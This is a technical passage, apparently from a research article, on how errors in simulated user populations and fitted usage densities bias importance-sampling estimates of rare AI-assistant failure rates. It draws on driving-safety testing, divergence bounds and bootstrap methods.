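Suppose 2% of users are emotionally dependent on the assistant and 1% have recently lost a partner. A tester who treats these traits as independent multiplies the frequencies and estimates that 0.02% of users have both. But bereaved people may be much more likely to become dependent. If half of them are, the true frequency is 0.5%, 25 times the estimate. If the assistant fails only on people with both traits, μ̂ is too low by a factor of 25, even though both published frequencies are correct.

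OpenAI's figures leave even more room for error. The company estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and it gives the same share for emotional attachment. It notes in a footnote that some users fall into more than one category but doesn't give the overlap. If the two categories were independent, about two users per million would fall into both, or about 1,600 of the 700 million weekly users. If the groups were identical, the overlap would be 1,500 per million, or about a million people.

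Survey statisticians often combine known frequencies by *raking*, also called iterative proportional fitting. It starts with a table of combinations of two traits and rescales the rows so that they add up to the known frequencies of one trait. It then rescales the columns to match the other trait, and repeats both steps until the table stops changing.

In the bereavement example, a tester with no information about how the traits combine might start with 25% of users in each of the four cells. Rescaling the rows so that 2% of users are dependent leaves 1% in each of the two cells for dependent users. The bereaved column still holds half of all users and should hold 1%, so the tester multiplies it by 0.02. The cell for both traits becomes 0.02%, the same figure as under the independence assumption, because the traits were already independent in the starting table.

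Raking never changes the *odds ratio*, a measure of how strongly two traits go together. It is the product of the "both" and "neither" cells divided by the product of the other two. The even table has an odds ratio of 1, while the true table, with cells of 0.5%, 1.5%, 0.5% and 97.5%, has an odds ratio of 65. Raking any table with an odds ratio of 65 would give the right answer. Both fitted tables match the known frequencies of 2% and 1%, so a tester can't tell which one is right by checking the totals.

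The association between the two traits has to be estimated from people for whom both are known. If 0.5% of users have both traits, a random sample of 1,252 people would contain about six of them. If the true figure were 0.02%, the sample would contain none about 78% of the time. Raking would then leave the cell for people with both traits at zero, because it only multiplies the starting value of each cell.

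The problem gets worse with more traits. Ten yes-or-no traits have ten individual frequencies and 45 pairs, but 1,024 possible combinations. Even if the tester knows the frequency of every pair, three traits may occur together more often than the tester would estimate from the pairs. A tester can keep the number of combinations manageable by using only traits that strongly affect the failure rate, and then measure how often each combination occurs.

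### Do simulated groups behave like real ones?

Testers usually give a simulated user a trait by describing a *persona* in the prompt, such as "a retired teacher who lives alone". Because the behaviour factors cancel, testers cannot tell from the weights if the persona behaves nothing like a real retired teacher.

Models sometimes show little sign of the persona they are given. *MatrAIx* (2026) assigned personas to several models and compared the age band each simulated person reported with the one in the persona. The two matched 16.3% of the time for GPT 5.5 and 16.9% for Opus 4.8, while random guessing would give 16.7%. These models may have used other parts of the persona, but a tester who weighted their conversations by how common each age group is would be relying on labels that had no visible effect on the stated age.

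Models reproduce combinations of traits less reliably than single traits. For *NepPlural* (2026), a benchmark based on Nepali discussions of migration, models wrote 108 texts for personas with four specified features. Three native speakers labelled the texts without knowing the intended persona. Their labels matched the specified intent in 59% of texts, the value orientation in 69%, the main motive in 75% and the emotional tone in 77%. All four matched in only 33%, somewhat more than the 24% expected if errors were independent. If an assistant failed only on users who showed all four features, a test with such personas could underestimate that group's failure rate by a factor of three.

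A persona may also change a model's answers without making them more accurate. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) compared models' answers with those of real people in the World Values Survey. Prompts that listed several demographic attributes gave no consistent overall improvement over prompts without a persona. The effects were concentrated in a few questions and in subgroups with few respondents. This is a problem for rare-event testing, because testers raise the probability of small subgroups the most.

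Other errors look like caricature. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that, across five models, self-descriptions by Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas tended to be less varied in meaning and to contain more *marked words*, which are words that distinguish a group's text from that of other groups. A less varied simulated group covers fewer of the conversation histories that real members of the group would produce.

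Adding detail to a persona can even make a simulated user less realistic. In their comparison of simulators with real conversations, Liu, Yun and colleagues gave three models either a generic persona ("a human user") or one written for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. They measured how much simulated and real users differed in disclosing personal information such as age, illnesses and relationships. On a scale from 0 to 100, the difference for GPT-5.2 grew from 58.0 with the generic persona to 91.5 with the detailed one, and it also grew for the other two models. GPT-5.2's users wrote an average of 2,102 words per conversation with detailed personas and 659 with generic ones, compared with 150 for real users. The emotions they expressed did become slightly more realistic. Models seem to tend to repeat the details of their persona, which a real patient asking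 about diet may not mention.

Exaggerating a trait's effect on behaviour can cause large errors when a failure requires several similar turns. In the earlier example, users with trait D seek reassurance with probability 0.2 per turn, and the assistant fails only after four requests in a row. If simulated D users seek reassurance with probability 0.3 per turn, their failure rate is about five times (1.5⁴) that of real D users.

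The effect of a trait also varies between models. *MatrAIx* ranked persona groups by their outcomes on each task and compared the rankings between pairs of models. The rankings pointed in the same direction in 14 of 22 comparisons, while chance would give 11 on average. Only one trait, the level of trust in a task called OpenBB, had a significant effect in all three models. A tester could therefore get a different failure rate for the same group by switching simulators.

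Simulators trained on real turns avoid some of these habits, but training one to reproduce a group requires logged conversations labelled with the trait. Even the donated histories contain little evidence of how demographic groups differ. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found 21 differences between age or gender groups with confidence intervals that excluded zero, but only four survived a correction for the number of comparisons. One of the four was in India, where coursework accounted for 26% of women's conversations and 18% of men's. Differences in rare behaviour would be much harder to detect than these differences in common behaviour.

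The behaviour of users with a given trait also changes over time. Among 449 participants with long histories, the share of conversations labelled "expressing" rose by 13.7 percentage points from their first three active months to their last three, typically 20 months later. The share rose for 81% of them, though part of the rise may be false positives. A tester who fitted a model of behaviour to the early months would describe the same people incorrectly less than two years later, even though their traits had hardly changed.

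### Base distributions in driving tests

Engineers who test self-driving cars have used similar models for a decade. Their equivalent of p is the *base distribution*, which describes how often other road users behave in different ways.

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, studied cars that cut in too closely. From 403,581 recorded lane changes, they used the 173,692 in which the gap between the cars was closing. They described each one by the speed of the car changing lanes, the size of the gap and the time to collision. They took speeds directly from the data and fitted standard curves to the other two variables. They plotted the gap against the time to collision, saw very little effect of one on the other, and then treated the two as independent at a given speed. Testers usually have less evidence than this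 that user traits are independent, but such a plot mostly reflects ordinary lane changes and might miss a link that appears only in dangerous ones.

The choice of curve raises a similar problem. An exponential and a Pareto curve fitted the reciprocal of the time to collision almost equally well, and Zhao and colleagues chose the exponential because it was simpler. The dangerous cases lie in the far tail, where the two curves can differ a lot. For example, under a Pareto curve with the same mean and a shape parameter of 0.05, values above ten times the mean are nearly five times as probable as under the exponential.

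O'Kelly and colleagues built something closer to a trait model. They trained a set of neural networks to imitate human drivers, using recordings of traffic on a Californian highway, and then fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the networks' last layer. Each simulated run drew one set of weights, which determined how the five surrounding cars drove, and also drew those cars' starting positions, directions and speeds. The 404 weights correspond to z, and the resulting driving corresponds to h given z. Because the importance sampling changed only the distribution of these draws, the probabilities of individual manoeuvres cancelled in the likelihood ratio. To keep the drivers realistic, they let the mean of each weight move by no more than 0.01.

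For the most dangerous near-misses and crashes counted, 100,000 importance-sampled runs gave a rate of 19.8 per million, with a standard error of 8.9. Plain sampling with 1.3 million runs gave 12.4 per million, with a standard error of 3.1. The two rates agree within their errors, which supports the weighting. But both methods used the same base distribution, so their agreement doesn't show whether that distribution matches real traffic.

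The base distribution used by O'Kelly and colleagues may not match real driving. They chose the distributions of starting positions and speeds themselves. The spread of the network weights comes from differences between trained networks, which need not match the differences between human drivers. The recordings also contain no information about how people drive near automated vehicles. The estimated crash probability depends on a sound base distribution, but the researchers point out that their method can still find dangerous situations when that distribution is wrong. Likewise, the failures that a conversation test finds are real even if their estimated rates are wrong.

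### Calibrating the base distribution to crash statistics

A newer driving test uses crash records to correct its base distribution. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, start with a traffic model that reproduces everyday driving and add human error. At each moment, every simulated driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Because the resulting crashes may not match real ones in kind or number, the researchers multiply the probability of each error type i by a factor Iᵢ. They predict the new rate of each crash type k as

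R̂ₖ = Σ Aₖᵢ · Iᵢ, summed over error types,

where Aₖᵢ is the contribution of error i to crash type k. They choose the factors that minimise the total difference between these predictions and the recorded crash rates, and keep each factor between 0.5 and 2. The formula assumes that doubling an error's probability doubles the crashes it causes. Liu, Wang and colleagues say that this holds only for small changes, so they rerun the simulation with the new probabilities and repeat the adjustment until the rates settle.

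A tester could calibrate simulated users in much the same way. The tester would first have them talk to the deployed assistant and count events that also appear in the real logs, such as messages with signs of emotional attachment (0.03% of messages, by OpenAI's estimate). If the simulated users produced such messages twice as often as real users, the tester would lower the frequency of the trait or the probability of the behaviour and rerun the simulation, repeating this until the rates matched. The calibrated users would then talk to the new assistant. Using the same classifier on simulated and real conversations would help, as long as its error rates were the same for both.

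The comparison with driving is limited because serious crashes leave wreckage and police reports, whereas a conversation in which an assistant encourages someone's dependence may leave no record outside the log. User complaints are a poor substitute, because at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the prevalence of forbidden content and confirmed user reports. Crash records also describe human drivers, so they provide a target that doesn't depend on the car being tested, while recorded failures in conversations depend on the old assistant as well as the users. If the old assistant is unusually bad at handling grief, a tester who matches failure counts may overestimate how many users are bereaved.

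The proportionality assumption also holds less well for conversations. If a failure needs four requests for reassurance in a row, doubling the probability of each request makes the failure 16 times as likely. Repeating the adjustment can correct for this, but only if the simulation contains enough failures to measure the change.

A model can match the observed total perfectly and still be wrong, because different combinations of traits and behaviour can produce the same total. If one model assumes that 1% of users have trait D and seek reassurance with probability 0.2 per turn, and a second assumes 2% and 0.168, both predict the same frequency of D users making four requests in a row across the whole population. Calibrating to that count therefore couldn't distinguish them. But if a new assistant fails after only two requests, the second model predicts 41% more failures among D users than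 the first. Counting runs of one, two, three and four requests separately would distinguish the models, much as Liu, Wang and colleagues match several crash types at once.

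## How an error in the target density biases the failure rate

The bias in the failure rate depends on which histories the fitted target p̂ gets wrong, so a measure of p̂'s overall accuracy is little help in predicting it. A p̂ that is very close to real use can still give a failure rate 14 times too low, and one that is far from real use can give the right rate.

### The bias identity

A tester who has p̂ in place of p draws histories from q and multiplies each result by p̂(h)/q(h). The expected weighted result is

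Σ q(h) · [p̂(h)/q(h)] · f(h) = Σ p̂(h) f(h) = μ̂.

The proposal cancels, as it did with the true density, and the number of runs doesn't appear. A better proposal or more runs brings the estimate closer to μ̂ but doesn't change the gap between μ̂ and μ.

Cell weights follow the same rule. A tester who uses them is in effect taking p̂(c) · q(h | c) as the fitted target, so changing which histories the proposal favours within a cell also changes the target. This is why their limit depended on the proposal. The same is true of trait weights, where the implied target is p̂(z) · q(h | z).

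To compare μ̂ with μ, multiply and divide each term by p(h):

μ̂/μ = Σ [p(h) f(h)/μ] · [p̂(h)/p(h)].

The first bracket sums to one over all histories and is the distribution of the histories on which the assistant fails in real use. The ratio μ̂/μ is therefore the average of p̂(h)/p(h) over real failing histories. If p̂ gives those histories, on average, a third of their true probability, the estimated failure rate is a third of the true rate.

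Dividing by p(h) works only if p̂(h) is zero for every failing history where p(h) is zero. If p̂ gives positive probability to failing histories that no real user would produce, such as strings of nonsense, their total Σ p̂(h) f(h) must be added to μ̂.

*Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2018) applies the same reweighting to reliability engineering problems, such as how high a dyke must be to hold back a flood. It estimates the failure probability under a changed input density by summing over the failures already simulated, each multiplied by the new density divided by the old. This takes no new simulations. A tester can likewise compute μ̂ for a second fitted target from stored test results, provided the tests covered the histories that are possible under the second target.

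The identity involves only the histories on which the assistant fails. A fitted target could get the share of coding questions and the style of greeting wrong, and μ̂ would still equal μ if the failing histories had the right probability on average. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the matching result for small errors. When a model parameter changes slightly, the relative change in a rare event's probability is the average change in log-density over that event alone.

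### Errors in the dependent-user example

In the earlier example with emotionally dependent (D) users, the assistant fails only after the user asks for reassurance at all four turns, and the true failure rate is 8.08 per million conversations. The table shows what happens if the tester mistakenly halves one of the three inputs. The probabilities of seeking reassurance are per turn, and the KL divergence includes the trait in what p̂ has to predict.

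| Error in the fitted target | KL divergence (nats per history) | Estimated rate (per million) | Estimate / true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.08 | 1 |
| D users are 0.5% of users, not 1% | 0.0019 | 4.08 | 0.50 |
| D users seek reassurance with probability 0.1, not 0.2 | 0.0018 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Other users do so with probability 0.01, not 0.02 | 0.0155 | 8.00 | 0.99 |

Halving the share of D users roughly halves the estimate. Halving their probability of seeking reassurance makes the estimate 14 times too low, although the divergence is slightly smaller than in the first case. D users account for 99% of real failures, and each of those histories has (0.1/0.2)⁴ = 1/16 of its correct probability under p̂. The remaining 1% of failures keep their correct probability, so the average ratio in the identity is 0.99/16 + 0.01 ≈ 0.07, or about 1/14.

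The last error has by far the largest divergence because it concerns 99% of users, but it barely changes the estimated failure rate. A tester who chose among these three wrong targets by overall fit would therefore reject the one that gives almost exactly the right failure rate.

### Trait errors and turn errors

A trait's frequency appears once in a history's probability, so a relative error in it changes the estimate by the same proportion, at least when nearly all failures come from people with that trait. The probability of a behaviour appears once per turn, and these factors multiply, so an error in it compounds. In the example, a 1% relative error in the share of D users changes the estimate by about 1%, while a 1% relative error in their probability of seeking reassurance changes it by about 4%.

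Longer conversations make the bias worse. If p̂ gives each user turn in the failing histories a log-probability that is 0.2 nats too low (a probability 18% too low), then over 20 turns the error adds up to 4 nats and the estimated failure rate is too low by a factor of 55.

*Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) gives a theorem of this kind for a tester who has to estimate the probabilities in the weight's denominator, each with a relative error of at most δ. After H steps, the estimate can be too high by a factor of up to (1/(1 − δ))^H or too low by a factor of up to (1 + δ)^H. With errors of up to 10% over 20 steps, it can be anywhere from 0.15 to 8.2 times the right value. Errors of the same size in the numerator, which contains p̂, give a similar range of 0.12 to 6.7 times the right value.

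The exponential growth does occur in the paper's example, a decision tree in which only one path earns a reward and every estimated probability along that path is too low by the same proportion. A failure that needs four requests for reassurance in a row has the same structure.

Errors that vary in direction bias the estimate much less. If the 20 errors were independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, the estimate would be only about 1.5 times too high. But a simulator's errors are probably not independent from turn to turn, because a simulator that makes the user too polite or too easily satisfied at the first turn is likely to do the same at the tenth.

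Rarer failures also tend to be more sensitive to the target. Merritt, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2021), in *Global sensitivity analysis of rare event probabilities*, took a scaled sum of five normal variables and let each variable's mean and variance vary by 10% around its nominal value. At the nominal values, the sum passes a threshold with probability 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. As they raised the threshold, making the event rarer, the spread of the computed probabilities grew relative to their mean, and they argue that this is typical of rare events. In the conversation example too, if the assistant failed only after ten requests for reassurance, halving D users' probability of making one would make their estimated failure rate 1,024 times too low.

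### What a small divergence guarantees

A tester could instead try to show that p̂ is close to p overall, but the two standard bounds for this approach are too loose for rare events.

The first uses *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Since f(h) always lies between 0 and 1,

|μ̂ − μ| ≤ TV(p, p̂).

When p̂ gives D users a probability of 0.1, the total variation between the two distributions of histories is 0.0025. The bound therefore allows an error of about 2,500 per million, while the actual error is 7.5 per million. Pinsker's inequality, which *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) states in bits, limits the total variation to √(KL/2) when the divergence is in nats. A divergence of 0.001 nats per history then allows an error of up to 0.022, so if the true rate is 10⁻⁵, the estimate could be over 2,000 times too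 high.

A sharper bound comes from the *data-processing inequality*: nobody can tell two distributions apart better from a summary of the data than from the data themselves. Here the summary is whether the assistant failed. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, give a version that also covers quantities between 0 and 1, such as f(h):

μ · ln(μ/μ̂) + (1 − μ) · ln[(1 − μ)/(1 − μ̂)] ≤ KL(p, p̂).

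The left side is the *binary KL divergence*, the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities μ and μ̂. When both rates are small, it is approximately μ · (c − 1 − ln c), where c = μ̂/μ.

If the true failure rate is 10⁻⁵ and the divergence is 0.001 nats, c − 1 − ln c can be as large as 100, so c can range from e⁻¹⁰¹ to about 106. The estimate could therefore be about 100 times too high, or practically zero.

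A fitted target can reach these limits. If the assistant either always or never fails on a given history, one such target is p with the probability of every failing history multiplied by 106 and all the others lowered by about 0.1%, so that the probabilities still sum to 1. Its divergence from p is 0.001 nats.

Guaranteeing an estimate within a factor of two at this rate would require a divergence below about 0.000002 nats per history. By comparison, the simulator UserLM-1b diverged from real users by at least 39 nats for every 100 tokens those users wrote.

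Dupuis and colleagues come to a similar conclusion about a third kind of bound, which uses the *Fisher information*, a measure of how much a model's log-density varies when its parameters change. As the event gets rarer, the bound on the relative error grows like 1/√μ, which is 316 when μ = 10⁻⁵. They call this bound "rather useless" and replace it with bounds based on *Rényi divergences*, which weight large density ratios more heavily than KL divergence does. The most extreme of these bounds depends only on the largest and smallest ratios. If p̂(h)/p(h) is between 1/3 and 3 for every history, μ̂ is within a factor of three of μ. This guarantee would be very useful, but checking that the ratios are in that range requires knowing p.

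### Held-out loss cannot certify a rare rate

Testers don't know the KL divergence either. They measure p̂'s average loss on held-out conversations, which reflects both the divergence and the unpredictability of real users. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the divergence can't in general be estimated from data, because it depends on the unknown density.

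The KL divergence is a mean, so it can hide large errors in the tail, the few histories that p̂ makes far too improbable. These errors matter when testing for rare failures. A theorem in the same paper shows that the share of real histories that p̂ makes at least N times too rare is at most KL/ln(N/e). With a divergence of 0.001 nats and N = 100, up to one history in 3,600 could be at least 100 times too rare. If the assistant fails on one history in 100,000, that share is about 28 times the failure rate, so it could include all of the failures.

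The mean and the tail can move in opposite directions. When Chen, Huang and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the tail sometimes got worse while the KL divergence kept falling. In other runs, the divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, but the tail did not. So a high loss on long conversations doesn't prove that the failure rate estimate is bad either.

A tester can use held-out loss to choose between two candidate models, but this may take a lot of data. In the example, the two candidates might give D users probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. If the held-out data contain text without trait labels, the losses differ by about 0.0004 nats per conversation, and it would take roughly 26,000 held-out conversations for this difference to reach twice its standard error. Most people would consider the two models equally good, even though their failure rates differ by a factor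 of 14.

Language models have a known tendency to underestimate the probability of rare sequences, which is another reason to expect a worse fit on failing histories than on average ones.

A more direct check is to count the behaviour that leads to failures. In a log of a million conversations, about 16 would contain four requests for reassurance and about 290 would contain exactly three. Under the candidate with the probability of 0.1, the expected counts are 1.2 and 67. Even a tenth of that log would probably be enough to reject it. But this works only if the tester already knows that repeated requests for reassurance lead to failures, because otherwise they wouldn't know what to count.

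### What effective sample size leaves out

Importance sampling has its own warning sign, the effective sample size. The usual formula is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², with wᵢ = p̂(hᵢ)/q(hᵢ).

The effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread over the tests, so it compares q with p̂ and doesn't involve the true density p. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) starts from a target the user has specified up to a constant and doesn't examine whether that target is right.

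If a tester draws all the test histories from a user simulator and also uses that simulator as p̂, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size equals the number of tests, which is the maximum. This holds even if the simulator generates distressed users 100 times too rarely, as in an earlier example.

The effective sample size formula also ignores which tests failed. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) show this in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* by estimating the probability of a value far from the centre when the target and the proposal are the same normal distribution. As the event gets rarer, the relative error of the estimate grows without limit, but the effective sample size stays at its maximum. They suggest a version that multiplies each weight by the size of the result, so that only the failures count in a failure test.

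The effective sample size among the failures is a better measure when failures are rare, but it can't detect a wrong target and may even be higher with one. With the proposal from the example in which half the test users have trait D and every turn seeks reassurance with probability 0.8, it is 51% of the number of failures under the correct target. Under the target that gives D users a probability of 0.1, it rises to 65%, because D users' weights are closer to everyone else's. The number of tests needed for a 10% standard error falls from 860 to about 650, so the estimate would look more precise to the tester even though it would be 14 times too low.

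The usual formula gives about one effective sample per 1,040 tests with either target, since ordinary users who never seek reassurance dominate it.

These diagnostics can mislead even when they are used only to compare q with p̂. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes how a badly chosen proposal can produce many failures with moderate weights and a small sample variance, because the rare histories with huge weights have not been sampled yet. In a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance estimated from 100,000 episodes was lower for 64 steps than for 32, which is impossible for the true variance. According to *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), the failure-rate estimate is also usually too low when there are too few samples. With enough runs, these problems disappear and the estimate converges to μ̂.

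### Histories that the fitted target rules out

If p̂ gives a failing history zero probability, that history's ratio in the bias identity is zero, and the estimate omits its whole contribution. If the target density is zero for 30% of real failures and correct for the rest, the estimate is 30% too low.

It is easy to give a possible outcome zero probability without noticing. Chen, Huang and colleagues give the simplest case, a coin that rarely lands heads. If the probability of heads is p and the coin is tossed fewer than 1/p times, there is a good chance of seeing no heads, and the best-fitting model then gives heads a probability of zero. The model's KL divergence from the true distribution is then infinite. Sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens and privacy thresholds that drop small groups also give some possible conversations zero probability.

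How much an error in the target density biases the failure rate depends on how failures happen. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024) studied the probability that a sum of many independent quantities exceeds a high level in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, and cut off the distribution of each quantity at some maximum. With *heavy-tailed* quantities, where extreme values are comparatively common, a large sum usually comes from one enormous term. If the cut-off removes such terms, the estimate is close to zero, so the error is almost as large as the true probability. With *light-tailed* quantities, a large sum usually comes from many terms that are each a little higher than normal, and even a much lower cut-off barely changes the estimate.

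Conversations aren't sums of this kind, so the result applies only by analogy. A failure triggered by one very unusual message resembles the heavy-tailed case, and a fitted target that omits that message misses the failure entirely. When a failure builds up over several ordinary requests, missing extremes matter less, but the per-turn errors described above matter more.

The simple remedy is to mix p̂ with a small share of a broader distribution, so that no history has zero probability. This keeps the failures in the sum, but their contribution is proportional to the share the tester chose. If one tester gives the broader distribution 1% of the total and another gives it 0.1%, their estimates for the previously excluded failures differ by a factor of ten.

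### When the error cancels in a comparison

Often a tester mainly wants to know whether a new assistant fails less than the old one. If both answer the same fixed histories with the same weights, part of the error in p̂ cancels. Let R_A be the average of p̂(h)/p(h) over the real histories on which assistant A fails, and R_B the same for B. The bias identity gives

μ̂_A/μ̂_B = (μ_A/μ_B) · (R_A/R_B).

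The estimated ratio of the failure rates is right if p̂ misjudges both assistants' failing histories by the same average factor. For instance, if B fails half as often as A on every history, the two average factors are equal, and the tester finds the correct ratio of two even if p̂ makes both rates 14 times too low. The estimated difference between the rates is still 14 times too small, which matters for predicting how many failures the new assistant would prevent.

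An error in p̂ can also reverse which of two assistants appears safer. Let A be the assistant that fails after four requests for reassurance, with a true failure rate of 8.08 per million. Assistant B never fails after those requests but always fails on an unrelated request that makes up 2 in a million conversations, so its true failure rate is about a quarter of A's. If p̂ is right about the unrelated request and gives D users a probability of 0.1, the estimated rates are 0.58 per million for A and 2 per million for B, which makes B look more than three times worse.

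The ranking is safe in one case. The estimated difference is

μ̂_A − μ̂_B = Σ p̂(h) · [f_A(h) − f_B(h)],

so if B is at least as good as A on every history, no choice of p̂ can make B look worse. Histories on which the two behave alike drop out, and a tester can concentrate on getting the density right where they differ.

Operations researchers have the same problem when they choose between designs using a simulation whose inputs are estimated from limited data. General Motors, for example, compares packages of vehicle features using a consumer survey that it ran only once. In *Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty*, Gonzalez-Hodar, Milz and Song (2025) warn that plugging in the estimated inputs may not reliably identify the best design, and that the bias from assuming the wrong family of distributions persists however much data the analyst has. They look for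 the largest difference between two designs under any plausible input distribution, using the same distribution for both. Errors common to both designs therefore still cancel, which they would not if each design had its own separate range.

All of this assumes that the histories are the same for both assistants. If each assistant writes its own earlier replies, the user simulator responds to different replies for each, and it may predict users' reactions to one set more accurately than to the other. For example, it might underestimate the log-probability of dependent users' requests by 0.2 nats after a warm reply but be accurate after a neutral one. Three such turns would make a warm assistant's estimated failure rate 1.8 times too low and leave a neutral assistant's unchanged, which would favour the assistant that encourages dependence.

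## Uncertainty ranges when the target is itself an estimate

The standard error of an importance sampling estimate is calculated as if the fitted target p̂ were exact. A range for the true failure rate μ has to be wider than this standard error implies, because p̂ is estimated from limited usage data with a model that may be wrong.

### Simulation error and input error

Write θ̂ for the quantities a tester estimates from usage data, such as the frequency of a trait. A different sample of users would have given a different θ̂, and so a different μ̂. The variance of the estimated failure rate is the sum of two parts:

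Var(estimate) = Var(E[estimate | θ̂]) + E[Var(estimate | θ̂)].

The first part is the *input error*, the variation in μ̂ from one sample of usage data to another. The second is the *simulation error*, the variation of the estimate around μ̂ for a given θ̂. More tests reduce the simulation error, but only more usage data can reduce the input error.

In the example with emotionally dependent (D) users, suppose the tester hand-labels 10,000 users, each with one four-turn conversation, and finds 100 D users, who seek reassurance in 80 of their 400 turns. The tester then estimates that 1% of users are D users and that their probability of seeking reassurance is 0.2, each with a relative standard error of about 10%. The failure rate includes the probability of seeking reassurance as a factor four times, so that probability contributes an error of about 40%, and the total input error is about 41%.

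With the best proposal in the example, 860 tests gave a simulation error of 10%. Combining this with the input error gives a total error of about 42%, and running 100 times as many tests would lower the total only to 41%. To reduce the input error to 10%, the tester would need about 170,000 labelled users.

### Reweighting the runs already made

The usual way to measure input error is the *bootstrap*: draw a new dataset from the old one with replacement, refit the model, and see how much the answer changes. If each refit needed its own tests, 1,000 refits with 100,000 tests each would take 100 million tests. Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, avoid this cost by reusing the original tests:

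1. Fit the model to the k observations of real use, which gives θ̂.
2. Run n tests from a proposal q. For each test, store the history hⱼ and the weighted result gⱼ = [p(hⱼ; θ̂)/q(hⱼ)] · yⱼ.
3. Draw k observations from the data with replacement and refit the model. Do this B times, which gives θ̂¹ to θ̂ᴮ.
4. For each refit b, compute a new failure rate as (1/n) Σ [p(hⱼ; θ̂ᵇ)/p(hⱼ; θ̂)] · gⱼ.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the B rates as the ends of a 95% range.

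The old fitted density cancels in step 4, leaving p(hⱼ; θ̂ᵇ)/q(hⱼ), the correct weight for the refitted model. All B rates come from the same tests, so their spread mainly reflects input error. A tester with few tests should add the simulation error.

Huang, Arief and colleagues tested the method on a problem with a known answer, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 5 (about 3 in 10 million). They estimated the variable's mean and standard deviation from 100 observations. Intervals that allowed only for simulation error were meant to contain the true probability 95% of the time but did so 1.8% of the time. The reweighted bootstrap's intervals contained it 94% of the time and were about 46 times as wide as the probability itself. With 10,000 observations, the intervals that allowed only for simulation error still contained the true probability only 19% of the time.

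They then applied it to a car that cuts in front of an automated vehicle. They took 12,304 recorded lane changes at around 30 metres per second, fitted exponential curves to the reciprocals of the gap and the time to collision, and ran 100,000 simulated lane changes. Including input error made the upper end of the range for the crash probability about 1.5 times as high. As they added runs, the simulation interval narrowed, but the input interval stayed about the same width.

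### If the model family is wrong

The method assumes that some value of θ in the model family reproduces the true distribution of real use exactly. Every refit belongs to that family, so the bootstrap can't reveal an error that the whole family shares. For instance, refitting an exponential curve never produces the heavier-tailed Pareto curve that fitted almost as well in the driving tests described earlier, so a factor of 1.5 may be much too small.

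This assumption is harder to defend for conversations. If the logs leave out Temporary Chats, or a simulator's sampling rule discards unlikely words, every refit has the same gap. Simplifying a trait model has a similar effect. Suppose half of D users seek reassurance with probability 0.1 per turn and the other half with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.2, so a model that treats all D users alike gives the same 8.08 failures per million conversations as before. But the average of 0.1⁴ and 0.3⁴ is 2.6 times 0.2⁴, so the true rate is 20.6 per million. With a million labelled users, the bootstrap range would run from roughly 7.4 to 8.8 per million. More data would narrow this range, but it would still exclude the true rate.

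Refitting can also be expensive. A table of trait frequencies takes seconds to refit, but a simulator needs another training run. Lam (2022), in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference*, gives an interval that is valid in large samples with as few as one refit:

estimate ± t_B · S.

Here S is the root mean square difference between the B refitted estimates and the original estimate, and t_B comes from Student's t distribution with B degrees of freedom. For a 95% interval, t_B is 12.7 with one refit, 2.6 with five, and close to 2 with many. If a single refit moved the estimate from 8 to 9 per million, the interval would run from zero to about 21. If five refits typically differed from the original 8 by 1 per million, it would run from 5.4 to 10.6. In Lam's test with 100 observations, intervals from one refit contained the true value 92% of the time.

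### Fitted inputs with missing tails

Usage data are scarcest in the tail of the distribution. Huang, Lam and Liu found that cutting off the tail makes estimates much less accurate for heavy-tailed sums than for light-tailed ones. Their theorems also show how high the cut-off has to be. Suppose we want to estimate the probability that 100 quantities, each with an average of 1, total more than 150. With a power-law tail, such a total usually comes from a single jump of about 50. The theorems guarantee a reliable estimate only if the cut-off grows faster than this jump as the number of quantities increases.

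With a light tail, such as an exponential one, the cut-off only has to grow with the logarithm of n. In this example, the 100 terms need an average of 1.5 to total 150, which suggests a cut-off of about 1.5 · ln 100, or 7.

If the tester uses the raw data as the fitted distribution, the largest observation is the cut-off. By Huang, Lam and Liu's approximate formulas, the exponential case needs about 100^1.5 = 1,000 observations, although the event has a probability of only about 6 in a million. A power-law tail with the same probability p needs more than n/p, or about 17 million, observations. In their simulations of a sum of ten terms and a probability of about 10⁻⁵, estimates from a million heavy-tailed observations were about as good as those from 1,000 light-tailed ones.

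The bootstrap did not reliably reveal the problem. With normally distributed data and a true probability of about 10⁻⁵, its 95% intervals contained that probability over 90% of the time, even with 100 observations. Those intervals were about 10,000 times as wide as the probability, so a user could at least see that the estimate was useless. With a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution, the intervals missed the true probability far too often unless there were about 10 million observations. A resample can't contain a value larger than the largest one in the data, so every refit lacked the same part of the tail.

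Huang, Lam and Liu then fitted a generalised Pareto curve to the tail of each resample, which usually helped. But the data came from a t distribution, so the curve was slightly wrong. When they fitted it to the top 5% of observations with one standard method, the intervals narrowed around a biased value as the sample grew. The share of intervals containing the true probability fell from 87% with 10,000 observations to 30% with 100,000 and zero with a million. Fitting only the top 0.5% worked much better.

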